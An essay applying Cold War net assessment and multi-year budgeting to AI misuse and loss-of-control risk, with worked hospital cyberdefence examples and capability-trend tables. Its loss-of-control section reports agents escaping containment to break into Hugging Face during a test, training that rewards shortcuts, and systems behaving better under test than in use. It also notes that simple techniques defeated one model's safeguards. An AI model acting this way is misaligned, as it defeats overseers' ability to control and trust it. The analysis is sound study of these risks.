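# Multi-year planning for catastrophic AI risk and the net assessment of offence against defence

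## What net assessment and multi-year programme planning are

Net assessment is a method of defence planning in which analysts compare two rivals' strengths, weaknesses and direction over many years. The Pentagon developed it in the 1970s for its contest with the Soviet Union. In the next step, multi-year programme planning, officials use the resulting judgement about the contest to design a set of funded activities that runs for more than one budget year and has one objective, dated goals and a named owner.

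Governments and AI companies now face a contest of this kind, between people who might use AI models to break into computer networks or make biological weapons and the people who have to stop them. The contest centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot later withdraw access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce.

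Planners with a fixed budget get limited help from a list of threats. They may learn from it that an AI model can help an intruder write attack software, but they also need to know whether defenders are keeping up, whether the gap between attackers and defenders is growing or shrinking, and where the next million pounds would narrow it most.

### Marshall's method

Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, gave net assessment its form. He directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) from 1973 to 2015. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) describes an office of about a dozen people with about $20 million a year for research. They sent their findings directly to the department's leaders so that nobody lower down could soften them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's closure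 in March 2025 but asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form.

Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from memoranda Marshall wrote in the early 1970s, which *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes at length. Marshall wanted "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries, including training, logistics, and the time and money each side needed to buy its equipment. Senior officials should learn from it whether the country had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what was causing it.

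The word "net" means that the assessment weighs two sides against each other. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, compares it to net profit, which is revenue minus costs. He also gives an example of estimates that left out such a deduction. In the 1950s, RAND analysts estimated how many Soviet bombers could strike the United States. A few people in the intelligence services knew that the engines of the Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that many would fail over the Arctic, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The studies therefore overstated Soviet striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it.

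Marshall's analysts considered periods much longer than a budget cycle or a presidency. Skypek says they extrapolated trends into scenarios twenty to twenty-five years ahead. They looked back about as far. A 1990 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which USAID summarises, mentions patterns of behaviour going back twenty years or more. Bracken gives the example of the Chinese missile force facing Taiwan, which grew from almost nothing in the mid-1980s to more than 800 missiles two decades later, although the change in any one year was small enough to ignore.

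Even a long comparison can mislead if the analyst counts like against like when the two sides are trying to do different things. Marshall made this point to the US Navy in the Department of Defense's *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (February 1974). The Navy's draft had matched American aircraft carriers one for one with Soviet missile ships. It left out submarines armed with torpedoes and showed a dramatic swing in America's favour as soon as one new missile, the Harpoon, entered service. Marshall agreed with the draft's general message but called its measures crude. He suggested plotting how many tons of ordnance each fleet could deliver at each distance. He also doubted the Navy's belief that the Soviets could outbuild it. Between 1968 and 1972, a bad period for American shipbuilding, the United States had launched 1,513,000 tons of naval vessels to the Soviet Union's 511,000.

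His deeper objection was that the two fleets had different missions. The American fleet had to keep sea lanes open and put forces ashore, while the Soviet fleet had the easier task of disrupting those operations. Even with parity in ships, the United States might therefore be unable to carry out its missions. Practitioners call such a difference an asymmetry, and much of their work is finding the asymmetries that matter.

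Marshall also paid unusual attention to how the rival organisation made its decisions. Bracken argues that Soviet design bureaus with political clout or prestige took a disproportionate share of the money, regardless of the strategic case, whereas many analysts of the time assumed that Moscow chose its weapons to exploit American weaknesses. Balzer (2024) describes similar earlier work by Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus. They concluded that the German invasion had predisposed the Soviets to spend heavily on air defence, for which they maintained a separate and very powerful service.

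Some of Marshall's followers think the United States exploited this habit. Foreign Policy (2012) reports the claim of three authors, led by Marshall's former military assistant Andrew Krepinevich, that the American B-1 bomber drew Soviet money into air defence at the expense of offensive weapons. The claim is hard to establish because it depends on what Moscow would have spent without the B-1. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials concluded that American analysts had underestimated the defence industry's influence on the arms build-up and so exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Marshall, who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded.

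The last feature of net assessment is that the assessor diagnoses problems and leaves policymakers to choose the solutions. An analyst who has already recommended a weapon has an interest in finding the weakness it would fix. Leaving out recommendations also allows for unwelcome findings about one's own side, which Skypek notes the armed services were not always eager to provide.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art* (2020) warns that a net assessment may need years of work, and that its results are idiosyncratic because they depend so much on the analyst's intuition. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, by Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, summarises a December 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants observed that decision-makers like short, quantitative measures even when these hide the underlying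 complexity. The participants advised watching the direction in which each side is moving and putting less weight on any single reading of the balance.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the method's record because many of the assessments are still classified. CSBA, a Washington research institute, published one on new military technology, with a caution that it was not typical of ONA's work, partly because it used so little secret information.

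### From Soviet missiles to a presidential directive

One of the better-documented cases began with two sets of observations in the mid-1970s. Skypek reconstructs it from a memorandum Marshall wrote in August 1976.

The first set concerned accuracy. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. The Soviet figure was falling, which made American missiles in hardened underground silos more vulnerable. Accuracy matters far more than explosive power against such targets. By the usual rule of thumb, halving the miss distance improves the odds of destroying a silo as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

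The second set was about how the Soviet Union was hardening underground facilities, dispersing industry, storing food and preparing to protect its officials and civilians. An analyst who looked only for threats might have overlooked most of this, because it could not be used to attack anyone.

Marshall compared both with the American doctrine of "assured destruction", under which the United States meant to deter an attack by being able to wreck the Soviet economy in return. If fewer American missiles would survive a first strike, and more of the Soviet leadership and economy would survive the reply, then the threat was weakening. The Soviet preparations also suggested that Moscow did not see nuclear war as the Americans did. Marshall's diagnosis identified a growing problem and its causes but did not recommend a weapon.

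ONA carried out major assessments of the nuclear balance between 1977 and 1979. Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent findings from them to the White House, and in July 1980 President Carter approved Presidential Directive 59. The directive gave the president more options for limited nuclear strikes and called explicitly for targeting Soviet political and military leaders, whom the Soviet Union was working hardest to protect.

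It is less certain how much of this was ONA's doing. The link between the assessments and the directive rests on the recollection of Barry Watts, who had worked for Marshall and called his influence subtle and "hard to nail down". James Schlesinger, an earlier defence secretary, had pressed for limited nuclear options in 1974, before those assessments existed. The assessments seem to have supplied an argument for the change, but nobody has shown whether Carter would have made it without them.

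### How it differs from risk and threat assessment

A threat assessment covers one side, the adversary. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on the agency's Soviet analysis, lists its main elements as the adversary's intentions, forces, and doctrine for using them. A risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of an event by the harm it would do, so an organisation can rank different kinds of danger on a single scale.

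A group of hospitals might use software with flaws that criminals could exploit with the help of an AI model. Using invented figures, a risk assessor puts the chance of a successful attack at 10% a year and the damage at £20 million. The expected loss is therefore £2 million a year, which the hospitals can compare with their figures for fire and flood. A threat analyst describes what the criminal gangs want, what they can do with the model, and how they usually get in.

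A net assessor measures both sides repeatedly. In the first year, the gangs need thirty days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and the hospitals need twenty days to install the repair. Two years later, the gangs need five days and the hospitals fifteen. The hospitals take a quarter less time than before, but they now finish ten days after the gangs instead of ten days before them.

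The three overlap in practice. A careful risk assessor would account for the hospitals' defences in the 10% figure and would raise it by the third year. But a single figure combines the attackers' progress with the defenders', so a manager cannot tell from it alone whether to pay for quicker repairs or for something else.

A threat assessment is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a net assessment. In 1976 a panel called Team B reviewed American intelligence estimates of Soviet strategic aims. Its members were already known for taking a gloomier view than the intelligence consensus. In its report, which the CIA has since released, the panel stated that it had not attempted a net assessment and had touched on American capabilities only for perspective. A reader could learn from the report what the panel thought Moscow wanted, but not whether Moscow was likely to get it.

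### Planning, programming and budgeting

Net assessment provides a diagnosis, and the Pentagon decides what to buy through a separate process, the planning, programming and budgeting system, which Robert McNamara introduced after he became defence secretary in 1961. Officials begin with objectives for what the forces must be able to do. They compare ways of meeting each objective and project the cost of the chosen one over five years. They turn the first year of the projection into a budget request, and Congress votes the money annually.

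The missile programmes of the mid-1960s show why the five-year projection matters. The department planned to spend $1.0 billion in fiscal year 1967, and $2.9 billion over fiscal 1967 to 1971, to replace its Minuteman I missiles with later versions. An official who saw only the annual request would have missed about two-thirds of the five-year cost. Poseidon, a new missile for submarines, was to receive $210 million in fiscal 1967 out of a development cost of about $1.1 billion, and was due in August 1970.

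The comparison of alternatives could be elaborate. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, compared civilian shelters, missile defences and bomber defences, looked for the best mix of the three, and examined what it would cost the United States to use them to cope with Soviet attacks.

Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, argues that a defence department, like a firm, must decide which outputs to produce as well as how to produce them at the lowest cost. Net assessment helps with choosing the outputs, which he says requires the department to assess the long-term competition periodically. Marshall had made a similar argument at RAND in 1972. As Andre (1990) summarises it in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, officials should choose a strategy for an area of the competition before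 they choose a weapon for it, and should try to reach their goals at less cost than the Soviets would incur in reaching theirs.

Officials have found it hard to keep net assessment and programme planning connected. Under President Eisenhower, a subcommittee of the National Security Council compared American and Soviet nuclear forces every year. McNamara, who designed the programming system, had the subcommittee abolished, partly because he thought its last report was an inadequate basis for planning guidance. In 1976 the connection was closer, at least on paper. The Department of Defense (1976) supported its budget for the following year with charts of American and Soviet trends, though the defence secretary admitted in the covering letter that no set of charts could give a complete account.

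The most deliberate attempt to join net assessment and programme planning came in 1986, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger launched the Competitive Strategies Initiative to make Marshall's way of thinking routine across the department. Andre records that it had essentially stopped working by January 1989. Watts thought that ONA's assessments had less effect under Weinberger than under Brown. Weinberger's support was evidently not enough to bring these ideas into ordinary budgeting.

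### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its best-known form in the 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend more, attack has the advantage, which analysts can express as a ratio of costs.

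Jervis separated this from the question of whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to wait. The answers can differ, since defence may be cheap to build over ten years while whoever strikes first on a given day still has a great advantage. The spending question matters more for a programme that runs over several years, because it affects what to buy, but the question of whether to strike first may matter more when responding to a sudden new capability.

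He also asked whether an observer can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. This is often difficult with AI models. A model that finds flaws in software helps both intruders and the engineers who repair those flaws, so we can learn little about who is ahead by counting capable models. The balance then depends on what each side still has to do and spend once a flaw is known.

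## Choosing the contest, the actors and the period

A team assessing "AI offence against defence" would not know what to count. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told The Cipher Brief that AI poses "a whole portfolio" of threats, including influence operations, cyberattacks, the theft of American models and military uses. Defences against one of these do little against the others. Repairing software faster, for example, does not prevent anyone from growing a pathogen. If defenders were gaining in one field and losing in another, an average of the two could show no change.

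Planners have to choose a domain, an attacker, a defender and an outcome that counts as a win. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), for example, covers only the cyber offence-defence balance. The choice of actors and outcome can change the answer as much as the choice of domain.

### Attacker, defender and what counts as a win

Public tests of open-weight models are probably a better guide to gangs and lone actors than to states. A gang that extorts money from hospitals wants an AI model that is cheap and does not refuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that did not get as far. A state intelligence service can afford either, and its specialists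 can do much of the work without AI. It may also have models that no outsider has tested, as Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief about China. A lone actor starts with fewer skills, so may get the most uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it.

The defenders also differ. A laboratory can watch how customers use a closed model and cut off those who misuse it. A hospital has no such control, and may have to wait for a supplier to repair its equipment. A health ministry can pay for repairs in every hospital but does not run their computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware crew (which locks a victim's files and demands payment) changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

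Which facts matter also depends on how fast the defender can change. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. But a hospital may be able to repair a server in those few months, before a gang has the tool to attack it.

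The same facts can count as success or failure depending on the outcome chosen. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 2% chance a year of suffering a successful attack, and that the attacks are independent. A single hospital will avoid a successful attack in 98% of years, but a ministry that wants no successful attack anywhere will miss its goal in 87% of years. Halving the risk at every hospital would reduce that only to 63%. The ministry might do better to accept that some attacks will succeed and aim to restore emergency care within a day.

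Planners might, for example, choose a contest between criminal gangs with open-weight models and one country's hospitals, in which the gangs win if they stop emergency care for more than a day. An analyst can collect figures for both sides. This contest leaves out hostile states and lone actors with pathogens, so a government will need several assessments. It makes sense to begin where the possible harm is large and extra money could still change the result.

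### Whether loss of control is a contest

Some of the most serious AI risks involve no human attacker. In a loss of control, an AI system does something its developers did not intend, and they can no longer stop or correct it. The opponent in a net assessment would then be the AI system.

The method arguably suits this problem, because people already describe it as a comparison of two trends. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that capabilities are advancing much faster than safety measures. An assessor could test that claim by comparing what AI systems can do unaided with the developer's progress in testing them, in alignment (training them to pursue the intended goals) and in containment (limiting what they can reach). The assessor need not track every capability. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could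 Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, picks out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the important ones in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions.

The comparison has to include the severity of failures as well as their frequency. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives expected harm as ε × r^t, where ε is the share of tasks on which a model misbehaves and the harm from each instance grows as r^t with time t. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory cuts misbehaviour from 2% of tasks to 0.5% over three years, while more capable models double the harm per instance every year. The rate falls to a quarter of its starting value and severity rises eightfold, so expected harm doubles, even though the laboratory would appear to be winning if it reported only the misbehaviour rate.

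This contest is difficult to assess because the same company builds the AI system and its controls. The company can slow the "attack" by delaying a release, whereas a hospital cannot slow a gang that attacks it. Some research helps both sides, since a model that is better at finding software flaws can also look for flaws in the containment. An AI system also has no budget of its own, so the offence-defence balance has no clear meaning as a ratio of costs.

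The "attacker" may not be a strategic actor. Soviet planners chose where to spend and reacted to what the Americans built, but an AI agent can do damage because somebody drafted its instructions badly or because its training rewarded a shortcut. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, containment failed whether or not the agents had anything like a long-term plan. Still, an assessor should not rule out strategic behaviour in advance. If a system behaved better under test than in use, the test results would overstate the developer's control, much as hidden forces distort an estimate of the military balance.

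The method therefore fits only partly. An assessor can compare the growth of capability with the growth of controls, and can study the developer as Marshall studied the Soviet design bureaus, by finding out which teams get the money and who can delay a release. The assessor should drop the ratio of costs, and should test whether there is an opponent that plans rather than assume one. Loss of control also needs a separate assessment from the one on hospitals, because the main defender is the laboratory.

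### How far ahead to plan

Marshall's analysts extrapolated trends over twenty years or more. That will not work for the task horizon, a measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. The task horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A three-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would reach about seven million years after two decades.

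Budgets cover a more manageable period, but even over that period the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. AI Futures, a forecasting group, put the doubling time of the task horizon at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). In a separate study of attacks on computers, the safety research firm Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

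A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. The table applies this formula to a 36-month budget and an 18-month lead time, the delay between ordering a protective measure and having it in use.

| Doubling time of the task horizon | Growth over 18 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | about 9-fold | about 80-fold |
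| 7 months | about 6-fold | about 35-fold |
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | about 4-fold | about 13-fold |

Starting from three hours, task length would reach about 38 working weeks by the end of the budget if it doubles every four months, but less than three weeks if it doubles every seven. A planner cannot design one set of defences for both outcomes with much confidence.

Still, projections from the two rates take time to diverge. They differ by a factor of two after a little over nine months, nearly four after 18, and more than fourteen after 36. This suggests keeping the three-year budget, since staff and equipment need steady money, but repeating the estimate at least every nine months. Anything with an 18-month lead time should be planned around the models that attackers will have on delivery, whose task horizon may be six to 23 times as long as that of the models available when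 the order was placed.

None of these factors is a forecast of harm. A 512-fold longer task horizon does not mean 512 times as many hospitals out of action, because an attacker still needs a motive and a vulnerable target, and defenders get better models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The test conditions also favour the attacker, since AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

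Harm may also rise in steps. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 stages, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with a stronger closed model up to stage 11, then stalled. A longer task horizon might help an intruder very little until it is long enough to carry the attack past the stage that matters, and then help a great deal. Harm could therefore grow more slowly than the task horizon one year and faster the next.

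Even as a measure of capability, the task horizon depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) the testers allow. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a task horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress.

Progress over the same period looks much less dramatic on another scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Three more years at that rate would add 42 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which was above the earlier trend, so the trend may be getting steeper. A budget that rose in proportion to either scale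 would be hard to justify, because neither scale measures damage.

### The diffusion lag and what fits inside it

For a defender against gangs, when a capability reaches an open-weight model may matter more than when it first appears in a laboratory. During the time between the two, called the diffusion lag, the developer of the closed model can still restrict who uses the capability, and selected defenders can use it to prepare.

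Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, or eight points on its index. These figures do not quite match, because eight points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. This may be because closed models improve in jumps, which can leave an open model far below a leader that overtook it only recently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

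AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months covers only cyber tasks. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI's internal tests from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag has shortened, although AISI does not claim to know whether it will keep shrinking.

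Other testers have reached similar figures. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in cyber ability to a closed model from February 2026 and in overall ability to one from December 2025. The Lyptus study found a lag of 5.7 months. Barry tested the later GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in October 2026 and reported the result in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Individual models can fall well outside the average. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed another new Chinese model significantly below the latest frontier models.

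A planner concerned with cyberattacks could reasonably use four months, since a defender who expects seven months and gets four has three fewer months to prepare than planned. There is no comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber tests to other capabilities.

Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the lag eventually vanishes depends partly on how performance is measured. They compare a developer that keeps raising its spending on computing power with one on a fixed budget. Both improve because chips and methods get better for everyone, but the first developer's effective computing power grows as b^t and the second's as a^t, with b greater than a. If performance P has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach it and the difference P(b^t) − P(a^t) shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, such as the task horizon, the first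 developer can keep or extend its lead.

The choice of winning outcome therefore matters again. If a gang wins by breaking into a server with a known flaw, a cheap model will eventually be good enough, and a better frontier model adds little. If winning requires a long campaign against an alert opponent, the owners of the best models may stay ahead. However, the theorem is about the long run, so a planner cannot use it to predict whether the cheap model will be good enough next year.

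Events in 2026 give some idea of how much defenders can finish in the time. In April, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks without human help. They found more than 10,000 software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Barry's lag, if he counted it from the model's release in August, would put GLM-5.3 at the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. On either estimate, defenders had months rather than years.

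After a flaw is found, the developer must still write a fix and get it to users, and attackers can study the fix as soon as it is public. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that for about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users had received them.

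In four to seven months, a hospital group could probably install existing patches, remove old accounts and rehearse restoring its records from backups. It is unlikely to replace its scanners or secure new money in a national budget in that time. If it ordered a measure with an 18-month lead time on the day a capability appeared in a closed model, the measure would arrive 11 to 14 months after the open-weight version. Slow measures therefore have to begin before anyone has demonstrated the capability they are meant to counter, so they depend on forecasts.

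### Planning when forecasters disagree

The forecasts are decades apart. In April 2025, AI Futures published a scenario with 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. It revised its forecast that December, when its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a date of "around 2030" and the date from its model for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was 2034. By April 2026 it was using the fast doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. In October 2026, Turner said superintelligence might be only 12 to 18 months away, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported on experts who thought it could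 come the next year.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. The Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI model could automate most programming, or help a gang close a hospital, long before it met that standard. The panel's medians also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely.

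Recent experience counts against forecasters who expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow, but the result supports his side of the debate, because he had argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a real possibility. The results also cover only 18 months, so they cannot settle a forecast about 2047.

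A planner with a 36-month budget does not need to settle it either. For a programme that runs from January 2027 to December 2029, a median of 2047 and a median of 2050 both mean that the event will probably fall outside the period. The chance that it falls inside matters more, and that chance can be meaningful even when the median is 2050. For the hospitals, it matters less than the doubling time and the diffusion lag over the next three years.

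Planners can turn the disagreement into a few scenarios. The hospital group might use three:

- The task horizon doubles every seven months, and open-weight models trail by seven months.
- It doubles every four months, and they trail by four.
- Somebody steals or leaks a restricted model, and the lag disappears overnight.

It then checks each proposed measure against all three. Quicker repairs and rehearsed backups help in every case and also protect against ordinary criminals, so they should get money first.

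Fist and colleagues apply a similar test to their proposals, most of which concern the automation of AI research. They favour measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They also want each measure to target only serious and irreversible harms, without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious laboratories or countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. They count 23 measures that pass. One group of these aims to extend the American lead over China, so it would appeal less to other governments.

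Measures that help in only one scenario need different treatment. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether governments should ever "pace" AI development by steering companies away from the riskiest research, but they argue that pacing will be impossible without preparation now. They therefore recommend preparing now but leave open whether to pace. Planners call this buying an option, which means doing a small amount of work now to make it possible to act quickly later.

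Options can be good value. In an invented example, a measure costs £10 million and prevents £30 million of losses if progress is fast, but none if it is slow. Without preparation, the measure takes 18 months to put in place, which is too late. For £1 million now, the hospitals can finish the design and choose a supplier, which cuts the remaining time to four months. They also name a trigger, an observation that will oblige them to go ahead.

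If p is the probability of fast progress, buying the whole measure now is worth £(30p − 10) million on average. Preparing now and buying only if the trigger occurs is worth £(20p − 1) million. Preparing is better than buying at once if p is below 90%, and better than doing nothing if p is above 5%. An official who puts p at 20% and one who puts it at 70% can therefore agree to prepare this year.

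The calculation works only if four months is soon enough. If the open-weight model arrives three months after the trigger, the hospitals will be late even with the preparation, and they will have to either buy the measure now or do without it.

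## How to measure attack against defence

To tell whether hospitals are gaining on the gangs, a planner needs a measure that can be compared from year to year. Jervis's successors tried to answer his question about relative spending with a number.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For computer networks, a planner can replace taking territory with whatever outcome would count as a successful attack. In an invented example, a group of hospitals spends £10 million a year on protection, and a gang would have to spend £200,000 to stop emergency care for more than a day. The ratio is 1 to 50, heavily in the gang's favour.

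The hospitals can find the £10 million in their accounts, but nobody can look up the £200,000, because it is the least a gang would need, and real gangs waste money or spend too little and fail. The ratio can also mislead when the defender is badly managed. If the hospitals spent their £10 million on equipment that nobody configured, an attack would be cheap, and the planner might wrongly conclude that attackers have the advantage in computer networks generally.

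A ratio that favours attack more does not always mean more harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two rival states, which do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a great advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive. A planner should therefore record damage separately from the ratio.

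### A balance between two organisations

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that any measurement must include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. Her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), compares the net benefit of attacking with that of defending. The result applies only to a particular attacker and defender, given their skills and aims. She attributes most of the apparent advantage of attackers to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders.

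Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions, a cost advantage of roughly ten to one for the defender. But both sides appeared to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so the costs probably mattered little to either.

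Slayton calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. But if the attackers valued a year's delay at $10 billion, and shorter delays in proportion, three months would have been worth $2.5 billion to them. Even a somewhat shorter delay could have been worth several times what they paid for the attack.

A criminal gang is more sensitive to cost than a hostile state, because it attacks for the ransom. If it expects £1 million from the hospitals, raising the cost of the attack from £200,000 to £2 million should send it elsewhere. A state that wanted the hospitals closed during a war might still pay the £2 million. The balance between attack and defence can therefore differ between attackers even when the hospitals and their software are the same.

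Valeriano (2017) objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with fairly cheap security. The objection is a good reason not to apply the ten-to-one figure to hospitals. It weakens the wider argument less, because Slayton herself says that breaking into information systems is cheap and that causing precise physical damage is expensive.

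### When both sides invest more

Even for one attacker and one defender, the balance may change as they spend more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that some definitions rule this out by assuming a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million must offset $2 million. They also object to treating success as all or nothing, because an attack on a country's infrastructure can partly succeed.

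They instead write the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. To measure the balance, a planner chooses a level of success S* and calculates

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}.

The denominator is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that much success. The defender's investment is the numerator, so a higher number means an easier attack. For the hospitals, R is £10 million divided by £200,000, or 50. If they double their spending to £20 million and the gang then needs £300,000, R rises to about 67, and extra investment has favoured the attacker. If the gang instead needs £2 million, R falls to 10.

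Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a companion measure, which is how well the attacker can expect to do at a given ratio of the two investments. It suits a planner who knows roughly what both sides invest. In either measure, investment can mean money, forces, or the value of what each side gives up, although that value is hard to measure.

An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as a historical example. France did not extend its fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

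They expect that in many contests, growing investment will favour the attacker at first and the defender once it is high enough. This happens when the attacker can find and use less well-defended places at low levels of investment, and the defender can cover nearly all the places where an attack could come at high levels. They think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions, but missile defence probably does not. A likely reason is that an attacker can keep adding missiles, so the defender can never cover them all.

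Their model of cyberattacks counts the undiscovered flaws in a piece of software. According to the account in War on the Rocks, as search improves, it first helps the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds them all, leaving nothing to exploit. This protects people only if the defender also repairs the flaws on the computers they use.

### An illustration with 100 flaws

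In this invented example, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each finds any given flaw with probability p. Patch deployment, q, is the share of the flaws found by the defender that are patched on the systems in use. The attacker can use any flaw it finds unless the defender has found and patched it, so the attacker has 100p(1 − pq) usable flaws on average.

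| Chance p of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws if q is 95% | Usable flaws if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | about 26 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | about 13 | 49.5 |

With 95% patch deployment, the attacker gains at first and then loses as both sides get better at search, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. The turning point is p = 1/(2q), or about 0.53. With 50% deployment, the turning point is p = 1, so the attacker gains from every improvement in search. Better search by both sides helps the defender only if enough patches reach the systems in use.

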